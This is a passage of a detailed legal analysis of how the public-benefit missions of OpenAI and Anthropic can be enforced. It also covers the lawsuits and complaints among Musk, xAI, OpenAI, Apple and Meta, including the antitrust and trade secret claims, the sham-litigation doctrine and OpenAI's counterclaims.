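The figures for OpenAI are approximate, because the statute counts shares and some classes may be worth more than others. Very few shareholders could sue OpenAI today. The Foundation and Microsoft hold enough shares, but the Foundation has almost the same directors as the company, and Microsoft is a major business partner. Employees can pool their shares, so a large group of them could in theory qualify if they held about $17 billion worth together.

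Listing OpenAI's shares would reduce the minimum holding needed to sue by a factor of about 8,500. It would increase the pressure on OpenAI to make a profit, but it would also let thousands more investors sue over the mission. Some might be competitors. Meta, for example, could easily buy $2 million of shares. Google already owns shares in Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Those shares carry almost no votes, but the minimum holding under section 367 depends on shares rather than votes.

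In a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. A competitor would therefore have to buy shares first and wait for a decision it could attack, and a court could still find it unfit to represent the other shareholders. Delaware has also closed one possible way around the ownership threshold. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, which left room to argue that a small shareholder could sue individually. The current section covers every type of action.

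It isn't clear how many shareholders have sued under section 367, or with what result. Few have been able to, because only large investors can sue a private company and few PBCs are publicly traded. ABC News gave the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems as examples of those that are, and described PBCs as large as OpenAI and Anthropic as uncharted territory. The two biggest lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct did not rely on section 367. Musk sued as a donor, and Bonta sued on behalf of the state.

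### Three ways to protect a mission

A plain PBC can change its mission the way any Delaware company amends its certificate. The directors propose the change, and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve it. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section that required special votes for certain amendments and mergers, but the legislature has since removed that requirement. An investor who controls most of the votes can therefore end the mission if the board cooperates. Musk's xAI, then a Nevada company, gave up its PBC status in 2024.

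OpenAI can't change its stated mission without the approval of the Foundation, which also appoints the company's directors. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board, so a need for cash would not force it to give up control. But because the Foundation's board and the company's overlap so much, the main obstacle to weakening the mission would be charity law.

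OpenAI must consider only its mission in safety decisions, a rule that Not For Private Gain called the most important concession the states won. The rule could also give small shareholders a way to sue. The ownership threshold in section 367 applies to suits that enforce the balancing requirement, and a shareholder could argue that a suit over the safety rule enforces a different requirement. This argument is speculative, and OpenAI would probably reply that the rule only adjusts the balance.

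Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Trust as Anthropic's main addition to the basic PBC form. The Trust owns a single Class T share, which gives it the right to elect and remove a majority of the board but no share of the profits. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

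When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it issued one Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. New shares can't dilute it, and it lapses only if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders.

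Changing Anthropic's stated purpose would normally require both the approval of the board, whose majority the Trust elects, and the founders' votes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's registration statement (the disclosure document for a stock listing) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

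The Trust almost certainly can't bring a balancing suit, because its only share has no market value. It could ask a court to make Anthropic seat the directors the Trust had chosen. Whether anyone can sue the trustees for neglecting their purpose depends largely on the trust agreement, which was not public in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

| | Plain PBC | OpenAI | Anthropic |
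|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | Shareholders | The Foundation | The Trust elects a majority, the founders the rest |
| Who can change the mission | The board and a majority of votes | The same, with the Foundation's consent | The board and the founders' share |
| Who can sue over it | Shareholders above the threshold | The same, and the attorneys general through the Foundation | Shareholders above the threshold |
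| What a court could do | Block a decision or send it back to the board | Also remove Foundation directors or restore charitable assets | Also enforce the Trust's right to elect directors |

Both companies have shares called Class N, but the shares carry different rights. OpenAI's give the Foundation control of the board. Anthropic's carry no votes except where the law requires them, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic also put about 847 million of them, worth roughly $70 billion at the listing price, into a fund for public benefit. That fund has no control over Anthropic, and the Trust, which does, has no financial stake in it. The OpenAI Foundation has both control and a financial stake, so unlike the Trust it has a financial reason to approve a risky release.

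### What the companies tell investors

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on its first page that the company has a "novel" structure. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's governance requirements. Lichtenberg reported that the filing also warns that ordinary shareholders generally won't be able to affect the result of any vote. They therefore can't use their votes to cut the company's spending on safety or to make it more cautious.

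The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that Anthropic dealt with these risks too briefly and played down how much profit it would give up for safety. He also noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. In a balancing suit, directors who had told investors that falling behind would ruin the business could cite that warning to defend almost any decision to press ahead.

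OpenAI filed its own registration statement confidentially in June and has since delayed its listing until the first half of 2027. The nearest public substitute for that filing is the set of warnings it gave investors in a funding round early in 2026. According to Newsfilter, the risks OpenAI listed included its unusual structure as a PBC under the Foundation and its litigation with xAI. Investors could lose money if the Foundation puts the mission first, so the warning about OpenAI's structure is mild evidence that the Foundation's control could cost the company money.

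OpenAI publicly overstates its legal duty. It describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission" in a way that makes the mission and commercial success "advance together". The statute requires directors to balance the mission against profit, which is necessary because the two can conflict. Anthropic's description of its duty is closer to the law.

These filings do create another legal risk, because a listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices may face claims under federal securities law, where the $2 million threshold doesn't apply. But those claims compensate investors for losses on their shares, so they would enforce the mission only indirectly, by making false promises about it expensive.

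### Lawsuits or board seats

Critics can make a strong case that a PBC's mission is mostly unenforceable. Only shareholders can sue, and they usually profit when the board neglects the mission. They must prove that a decision was uninformed, conflicted or absurd, and the company sets the standard for its own success. Before the October 2025 settlement, Not For Private Gain argued that even a controlling shareholder's powers would not make up for the directors' weak duty to the mission. OpenAI's earlier operating agreement put the mission first in all decisions, but its certificate of incorporation now does so only for safety and security.

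Lawsuits were arguably never the main protection for a public benefit corporation's mission. A court can act only after somebody with standing has found and proved a breach, but whoever controls the board can replace directors for bad judgement alone, before any harm occurs. According to the Harvard article, Anthropic wanted a legal structure that committed it to safety while still allowing profits, and it added the Trust because it did not think the PBC form was enough.

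This reply is right about day-to-day decisions. A judge is unlikely to decide whether a model needs another month of testing, and Kolter's committee at OpenAI says it has delayed releases. But the people who control the board need some independence from management and financial pressure. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, he was back in five days. A year later, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Anthropic has more room to refuse such terms because it has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. But he also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need investors again.

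Lawsuits matter most when the people who control the board stop caring about the mission, and OpenAI's design has an advantage in that case. Its Foundation is a charity, so two public officials can take its directors to court. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to favour profit, but no comparable official is responsible for supervising them. An attorney general could still sue Anthropic under consumer protection or nuisance law, as Bonta sued OpenAI, without relying on the company's mission.

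The Trust's powers are also narrower than its right to elect a majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. The Trust had also not used all its power. In early October, before the listing, loops wrote that it had filled only three of the four seats it could fill on the seven-seat board. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie.

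## What other legal claims have AI companies brought against their rivals?

Very few AI companies could face a suit like *Musk v. Altman*, because very few began as charities. Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta have always been businesses. Anyone suing one of them must rely on law that applies to every company, mainly antitrust law, which protects competition, and trade secret law, which protects confidential know-how. Musk's companies have used both against OpenAI while he was suing it over its mission. Apart from Musk, Meta seems to be the only competitor that has complained to the authorities about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

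### Meta's letter to California

Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, after news of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, and urged him to stop the plan. According to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), Meta argued that approval would have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" and set a dangerous precedent, because start-ups could enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable.

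This is partly an argument about fair competition. An ordinary start-up's backers get no tax deduction for their money, so a company that raises charitable gifts and later turns into a business has had a cheaper start than its rivals. But the advantage was small for OpenAI, because investors in its for-profit arm supplied far more money than donors did. OpenAI probably gained more from its reputation as a charity, which Brockman called its "biggest tool" in 2018.

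Musk's original damages claim was closer to what Meta had described, since it sought an investor's return on charitable gifts.

By sending a letter instead of suing, Meta also didn't have to prove anything, hand over its own documents or risk a counterclaim. Bonta never announced any action in response, and many others had also objected by the time OpenAI dropped the plan.

### The antitrust claims in Musk's federal suit

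In his federal case, Musk also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. Among other things, he alleged that OpenAI had made investors agree not to fund rival AI companies and had illegally shared board members with Microsoft (China Daily, 2025).

The claim about investors depends on who agreed with whom. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are strictest with "horizontal" agreements, which are between competitors. If several competing investors agree not to fund a company, a court may treat the boycott as illegal "per se", without considering business justifications. A "vertical" agreement, such as one between a company and its investor, is usually illegal only if it does more harm than good to competition. Microsoft argued that its relationship with OpenAI was vertical.

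The claim about directors relies on a rule that generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, had also been a director of OpenAI, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, had been a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings. OpenAI said the claim was moot because both had left.

In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). A statement of interest lets the government advise a court on the law in a case to which it isn't a party. The agencies said of the investors that a partly vertical boycott can still be illegal per se if it also has a horizontal element. They said of the directors that people who leave a board may take sensitive information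 with them, and that observers are not exempt.

Both points helped Musk, but the agencies wrote "without commenting on the facts as alleged", according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. Ferguson (2025), an FTC commissioner who became the agency's chairman twelve days later, was less neutral. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, he welcomed the filing as a change "after a multi-year war against Elon Musk", although he would have left out its argument about the FTC's own statute.

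In March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion before trial, she also refused an injunction on Musk's antitrust claims for lack of evidence. Law360 reported her finding that xAI "could not provide a single declaration from an investor" to support its theory. She saw no direct evidence of a horizontal agreement to boycott, and she would not infer one from Microsoft's being a major investor in OpenAI and working closely with it.

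After this ruling, the claims were still pending in the summer of 2026. The claim about directors now has little practical value, since the normal remedy is to end the overlap, and Hoffman and Templeton have left. The claim about investors matters more, because keeping rivals from raising money would be a very effective way to compete in an industry that needs so much capital. But to win, xAI will need investors willing to testify that they wanted to fund it and that their agreement with OpenAI stopped them.

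### xAI's trade secrets

xAI sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its engineers to get at its confidential information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that the alleged secrets included source code for the Grok chatbot. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, it is not enough that an employee took something and then joined a competitor. The plaintiff must connect the competitor to the theft, for example by showing that it used the secret or acquired it knowing that someone had obtained it improperly.

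Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but gave xAI until mid-March to amend it. The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI said that OpenAI was "lagging" in the training methods Li understood and that it wanted to know what had gone into Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI said it never acquired any xAI secrets and that Li never worked for it. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

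On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that this did not imply OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise, an employer could be sued every time it asked about a candidate's last job. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the ruling as finding that xAI had, at most, described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the statute does not forbid.

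xAI filed its notice of appeal on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, arguing that the case "should never have been filed". The statute allows such an award against a plaintiff who sued in bad faith, so OpenAI's request is also an accusation about motive.

In its opening brief of 24 August, xAI argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given bad actors "a roadmap" for avoiding liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). This argument has some force, because proof that a company encouraged a leak is usually in that company's own messages, which a plaintiff sees only if the case reaches discovery. Musk's mission suit did reach discovery, which produced Brockman's private notes. Lin's answer is also strong, because job interviews in a field where a few hundred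 people know the important methods will always come close to somebody's secrets. The Ninth Circuit will review her reasoning without deferring to it, so xAI starts from a better position than Musk would if he challenged a jury's finding about what he knew.

Apple brought a similar suit against OpenAI the same July, four days before OpenAI asked for its costs. Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight* describes Apple's claim that OpenAI worked with former Apple employees to misuse confidential information and speed up its consumer hardware business. The defendants also include two of those former employees and io Products, a hardware company. In October OpenAI told the court that one of its own former employees had taken files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells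 Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Judge Edward Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

### The ChatGPT deal with Apple

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into its devices. Musk said the same day that he would ban Apple devices at his companies if Apple integrated OpenAI's technology into its operating system. On 25 August 2025 xAI and X Corp., the company behind Musk's social network, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They alleged that the two had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots by making ChatGPT the only chatbot inside Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

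The plaintiffs say that the deal deprives Grok of training data as well as customers, because OpenAI receives the questions and answers of people who use ChatGPT on their iPhones and Grok does not. This is a conventional antitrust claim, and its strength depends on how many users the deal moved to ChatGPT and whether they could easily have opened Grok instead.

In a February 2026 motion, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying relevant messages. It relied on a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who said that disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company". He had communicated with Musk about business only through the messaging services Signal and XChat, and Musk had set the messages to disappear within a week. OpenAI also complained that xAI had not yet produced any internal documents about the substance of its claims. It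 asked the judge to prohibit further deletion and grant other remedies.

The witness had moved from xAI to OpenAI, so the account calls for caution. But in the 2022 litigation over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware judge had already found it likely that people around Musk had let Signal messages delete themselves. In September 2025 the federal court in Oakland also found that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk produced in *Musk v. Altman*. Companies that sue each other this often must disclose internal records to each other. Such disclosures hurt OpenAI's leaders in Oakland, and a plaintiff who keeps few records may avoid similar harm.

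On 14 September 2026 X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) dropped Apple from the suit. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reported that their filing gave no reasons and that the claims against OpenAI would continue. The next day OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, because its terms might undermine the remaining allegations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had agreed to offer Grok too, for instance, it would be harder to argue that the ChatGPT deal still shut Grok out. The court denied the motion, finding the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported.

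OpenAI now faces the trial alone, which is risky because a defendant who loses an antitrust conspiracy case can owe three times the harm caused by the whole conspiracy, minus what the other defendants have paid to settle. Judge Mark Pittman will hold the jury trial in March 2027, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that credits Reuters.

### OpenAI's complaints about Musk

OpenAI has also accused Musk of wrongdoing, in its counterclaims and in letters to officials. On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the Oakland trial, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Jennings. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that he asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Kwon described Musk's early proposal to merge OpenAI with Tesla, his bid for the nonprofit's assets and his lawsuit as successive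 attempts to take control of the charity "for his personal gain".

The letter also accused Musk of working with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to undermine OpenAI. Russell writes in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Kwon cited a New Yorker story, published that day, reporting that Musk had hired investigators to compile damaging material on Altman, partly by tracking his flights. This may show how far Musk would go, but none of the evidence Russell describes shows an agreement between Musk and Zuckerberg, and companies with the same competitor often want the same things without coordinating.

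Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also invoked its charity, telling Russell that the conduct put at risk money "supposed to go to the public good". OpenAI was asking the charity's supervisors to protect it from Musk, who had earlier asked a court to protect it from Altman. Both sides could cite the same assets and the same duty to the public.

Bonta's office said that it was reviewing the letter. Neither attorney general seems to have announced an investigation of Musk since.

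### Complaints from people with no competing business

On 9 January 2024, seven weeks before Musk first sued, Public Citizen, which does not compete with OpenAI, argued to Bonta that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. After Musk filed his complaint, Public Citizen wrote to Bonta again and said that the crux of the complaint was "the same as the question we raised in our January 9 letter". It cited Musk's allegations, including those about the secrecy of GPT-4, as further evidence.

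KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that in April 2025 the coalition that petitioned Bonta told him OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets and had let them be "diverted for private profit". The Japanese investor SoftBank had promised OpenAI tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI became a for-profit company, and OpenAI was still waiting for the money. OpenAI replied that Musk was already litigating some of the petition's arguments and that many of them would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The petitioners and Musk were working from the same public documents, so the overlap doesn't show that the petitioners were helping him.

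Musk's suit helped these groups by giving them evidence they had no power to demand. On 6 May 2026, during the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) said that testimony had revealed new details of how OpenAI abandoned its mission for profit. The agreement still stands, although Bonta has since sued OpenAI over safety.

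Other complaints do not depend on a charitable mission. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so private groups can only report breaches. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. SB 53 also covers Anthropic, Google and xAI, so it applies to companies whose safety promises no donor or charity regulator could enforce.

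Antitrust law can conflict with a charitable mission. In September 2026 AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the plaintiffs describe as a collective decision to slow down AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A charity devoted to safe AI might think its mission required such a pact, and OpenAI similarly promises in its charter to stop competing in some circumstances. If the users win, a company that keeps a safety commitment jointly with its competitors could face triple damages.

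### What only a mission-based claim can seek

A business claim protects something the plaintiff has, such as a trade secret or a fair chance to compete. The court can stop the harmful conduct and award money, but the defendant can still run its business for its owners' benefit.

The orders Musk requested in April 2026 under his trust claim would have made OpenAI a nonprofit again, which no trade secret or antitrust claim could have done. xAI's own suit sought to keep its methods confidential, while Musk was asking another judge to hold OpenAI to publishing its work. The two positions are legally consistent because xAI is an ordinary business and doesn't owe the public that openness. But a rival that won both cases would learn from OpenAI's work while keeping its own methods secret.

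A mission-based claim also avoids the questions that have given xAI the most trouble. Musk didn't have to show that OpenAI had market power, that investors had turned xAI away or that anyone had taken xAI's secrets. He could also point to "the public interest at stake", one of Gonzalez Rogers's reasons for offering an early trial on the conversion claim, according to Courthouse News. A jury decided his trust claim before any court reached the merits of the other claims.

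Money recovered in a lawsuit over charitable mission goes to the charity, whereas antitrust plaintiffs can keep their triple damages. A rival also needs standing as a donor, which it can't get by donating after the conduct it is suing over.

| Who complained | Duty invoked | Did it depend on a mission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, against OpenAI and Microsoft | Keep to the terms of his gifts | Yes | Jury found the claims too late, May 2026 |
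| Meta, to California | Keep charitable assets out of private hands | Yes | No announced action on the letter; states settled with OpenAI in October 2025 |
| Public Citizen and the 2025 petitioners, to California | Keep to the charity's purpose | Yes | Same settlement |
| EyesOnOpenAI, to California | Keep to the charity's purpose | Yes | Agreement not reopened |
| OpenAI, to California and Delaware, about Musk | Compete fairly; leave the charity's assets alone | Partly | California said it was reviewing the letter |
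| Musk's side, against OpenAI and Microsoft | Antitrust: no investor boycott, no shared directors | No | Injunction refused in March 2025; claims pending |
| xAI, against OpenAI | Do not misuse trade secrets | No | Dismissed for good in June 2026; on appeal |
| X and xAI, against Apple and OpenAI | Antitrust: no exclusionary deal | No | Settled with Apple; trial against OpenAI in March 2027 |
| Apple, against OpenAI | Do not misuse trade secrets | No | Trial in July 2027 |
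| The Midas Project, about OpenAI | Follow the published safety framework (SB 53) | No | OpenAI denied a breach |
| AI users, against four developers | Antitrust: no agreement to slow down | No | Filed in September 2026 |

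## When does a lawsuit against a competitor become unlawful?

OpenAI has long accused Musk of using the courts to hurt a competitor. Under American law, it is very hard to turn that accusation into a successful claim, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes the courts. A company that sues a rival is exercising a constitutional right, even if it wants the rival to fail.

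### The right to petition and its limit

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine is named after two Supreme Court cases about lobbying, in which the Court held that antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning officials, even if they do it to destroy a competitor. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers against competing trucking companies. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company complained that a union and the large mine operators had lobbied for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

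In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court extended the rule to lawsuits but let the plaintiffs proceed. They alleged that their competitors had opposed every licence application they made, whatever its merits. In *Noerr*, the Court had already said that petitioning loses its protection if it is a "mere sham" to cover an attack on a competitor's business.

The modern test for a sham comes from *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented videodiscs to its guests to watch in their rooms, and eight film studios sued it for copyright infringement. The hotel replied that the suit was a sham meant to monopolise the market. The studios lost on copyright, but the Supreme Court still refused to call their suit a sham, because the law on the point had been unsettled and they had reasonable grounds to sue. Justice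 Clarence Thomas set out a test with two steps:

1. The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. Only if the suit is baseless does a court consider motive. It then asks whether the plaintiff was trying to harm a competitor through the legal process itself, as opposed to its outcome.

The studios wanted an outcome, a court order to stop the hotel from renting out their films. A company that doesn't care who wins, as long as its rival has to pay lawyers and reassure nervous investors for two years, is using the process of litigation to hurt it. But the law protects even that company if its claim is reasonable. Courts ask whether the claim is reasonable before they examine motive, partly because evidence of motive comes mostly from the plaintiff's private files, and people would hesitate to sue if every defendant could demand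 to see them.

A different test applies to a series of suits. In *USS-POSCO v. Contra Costa County Building Trades Council* (1994), the Ninth Circuit asked whether unions had filed 29 legal actions as a policy, regardless of merit. The unions had won more than half of them, so the court found no sham.

California's litigation privilege also bars most claims over statements that people make in a court case to advance it, even if the statements are false and malicious. The privilege does not cover everything a litigant tells the press. In *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), a state appeals court refused to apply it to accusations that representatives of the singer Michael Jackson made publicly against an opposing lawyer.

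The privilege also permits a claim of malicious prosecution, which lets the target of a groundless suit sue afterwards. But the target must first have won on the merits, and the California Supreme Court decided in *Lackner v. LaCroix* (1979) that a win on the statute of limitations doesn't count. The May 2026 verdict therefore gives OpenAI no basis for such a claim.

### Was Musk's suit baseless?

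The claims that reached the jury almost certainly were not baseless in the legal sense, which would mean that no reasonable litigant could have expected to win. When Gonzalez Rogers refused an injunction in March 2025, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive", according to Law360, and considered it a toss-up whether a charitable trust existed. Ten months later she ruled that a reasonable jury could find for Musk. That ruling would be hard to reconcile with a finding that his claims were baseless.

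OpenAI could argue that Musk should have known he was years too late. That argument looks stronger in hindsight, but before trial the judge twice declined to dismiss the claims as late. The hotel case, which the studios lost, also shows that losing doesn't make a suit a sham.

Musk's weaker claims are easier to challenge as unlawful. In August 2025 the judge threw out his racketeering claims for good, and in June 2026 another judge did the same to xAI's trade secret suit. OpenAI might try to present these as part of a pattern of suing without regard to merit, but that would be difficult to show. Musk and his companies have filed only four suits against OpenAI since 2024, with mixed results: he withdrew one, took part of another to a jury, lost the third (subject to appeal), and has a trial date in the fourth.

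Some of Musk's conduct within the case looks more like use of the legal process as a weapon. When he replaced his damages claim with a new list of remedies three weeks before trial, OpenAI (2026) accused him of "sandbagging the defendants and injecting chaos into the proceedings". But that accusation is about motive, which a court considers only after it finds the suit baseless. Judges usually deal with such tactics by refusing late changes or making one side pay the other's costs. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI has asked for its costs in the trade secret case.

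### The counterclaims

In April 2025 OpenAI filed two counterclaims under California law against Musk and xAI, one for unfair competition and one for interfering with its business relationships. It did not bring a separate claim for sham litigation. Both counterclaims are based on one event, Musk's February 2025 offer to buy the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI (2025) presents the offer as part of a "relentless" campaign that began when ChatGPT succeeded without Musk, so news reports such as BNN Bloomberg (2025) described the counterclaims as being about a "years-long harassment campaign". OpenAI uses the rest of the campaign mainly to show why a court should order him to stop.

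This was sensible drafting, because the law protects most of the other conduct.

| What OpenAI complains of | What kind of act it was | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Musk backed a six-month pause on AI stronger than GPT-4, days after quietly incorporating xAI (March 2023) | Public speech | Strong |
| His lawyer demanded OpenAI's internal documents without disclosing xAI (2023) | Possibly preparation for a lawsuit | Uncertain |
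| He sued in state court and withdrew the day before a hearing (2024) | Petitioning a court | Strong, unless the suit was baseless |
| He urged two attorneys general to make OpenAI auction its assets | Petitioning officials | Strong |
| He called OpenAI "evil" and "a total scam" on X | Public speech | Strong for opinions, weaker for false statements of fact |
| He publicised an offer that OpenAI says was fake (February 2025) | Business conduct | Weak, on the judge's 2025 ruling |

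The protection for letters to officials also helps OpenAI, because it covers Kwon's April 2026 letter asking the same two attorneys general to investigate Musk.

### The $97.4 billion offer

On 4 February 2025 Gonzalez Rogers heard Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring. Six days later, before she had ruled, his lawyer in the case sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The buyers were xAI and a group of investment firms, several of which had already backed Musk's companies. According to OpenAI, the lawyer gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before the board had received it. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February.

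OpenAI has fairly good evidence that Musk never meant to complete the purchase. The offer letter did not show where the money would come from. It gave a price based partly on OpenAI's financial "projections", which OpenAI says it had never shown to any of the investors. One of them, Ron Baron, admitted on CNBC that he had done very little work on the offer and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He also suggested that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI and obtain "discovery".

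OpenAI adds that the price was a joke, a reference to "974 Praf" in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. This is weak evidence, because Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter, at $54.20 a share, also contained a joke, and he did buy the company. But he had signed a binding agreement with Twitter, which sued to enforce it, while a letter of intent normally leaves both sides free to withdraw.

Axios reported three days after the offer that Musk would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That fits both OpenAI's claim that the offer was a spoiling tactic and the simpler explanation that Musk opposed the sale of the charity's assets but wanted the charity to get a high price if the sale went ahead.

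The harm that OpenAI alleges is awkward for it because one of the companies bringing the counterclaims is OpenAI, Inc., the charity. OpenAI complains that Musk's offer was an attempt to artificially raise the minimum value of the charity's stake. A higher price would have been bad for OpenAI's investors but good for the charity, and Musk offered more than three times the value of the roughly $30 billion stake then under discussion. OpenAI can reply that an offer nobody intends to honour only causes confusion, and that the board still had to spend money on lawyers and financial advisers to assess it.

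OpenAI also faces legal difficulties. Under California's unfair competition law, a private company can get an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from it, but not damages. OpenAI paid its own advisers, not Musk, so he may have nothing to return. Any damages would have to come from the interference claim, which requires a separate wrongful act. OpenAI names the unfair competition as that act, so the interference claim depends on the unfair competition claim. Its filing is also vague about lost business, alleging in the case of investors that the offer "may ultimately raise" the cost of capital.

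### Musk's defence and the rulings

Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims in May 2025. His lawyers argued that his letters to officials and opposing lawyers were "lawful, justified, and protected" by both Noerr-Pennington and California's litigation privilege, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). They also called the logic of the allegation that the offer had defrauded the public "circular", according to Mealey's' *Musk* (2025). OpenAI urged the judge to hear the counterclaims in the early trial she had offered rather than put them on hold, according to a Reuters story carried by WIFC.

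Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims on 12 August 2025, finding them "sufficient", according to *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* (The Hill). More importantly, she reasoned that Musk's promotion of the offer in the media was too far removed from advocacy in court for the litigation privilege to cover it, according to *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025). *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) likewise describes the surviving claims as concerning the public sharing of the letter.

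The ruling seems right that a business offer doesn't become a court filing just because a party's trial lawyer sends it. But the judge decided only that OpenAI's allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. She did not find that the offer was fake or that anyone had harassed OpenAI.

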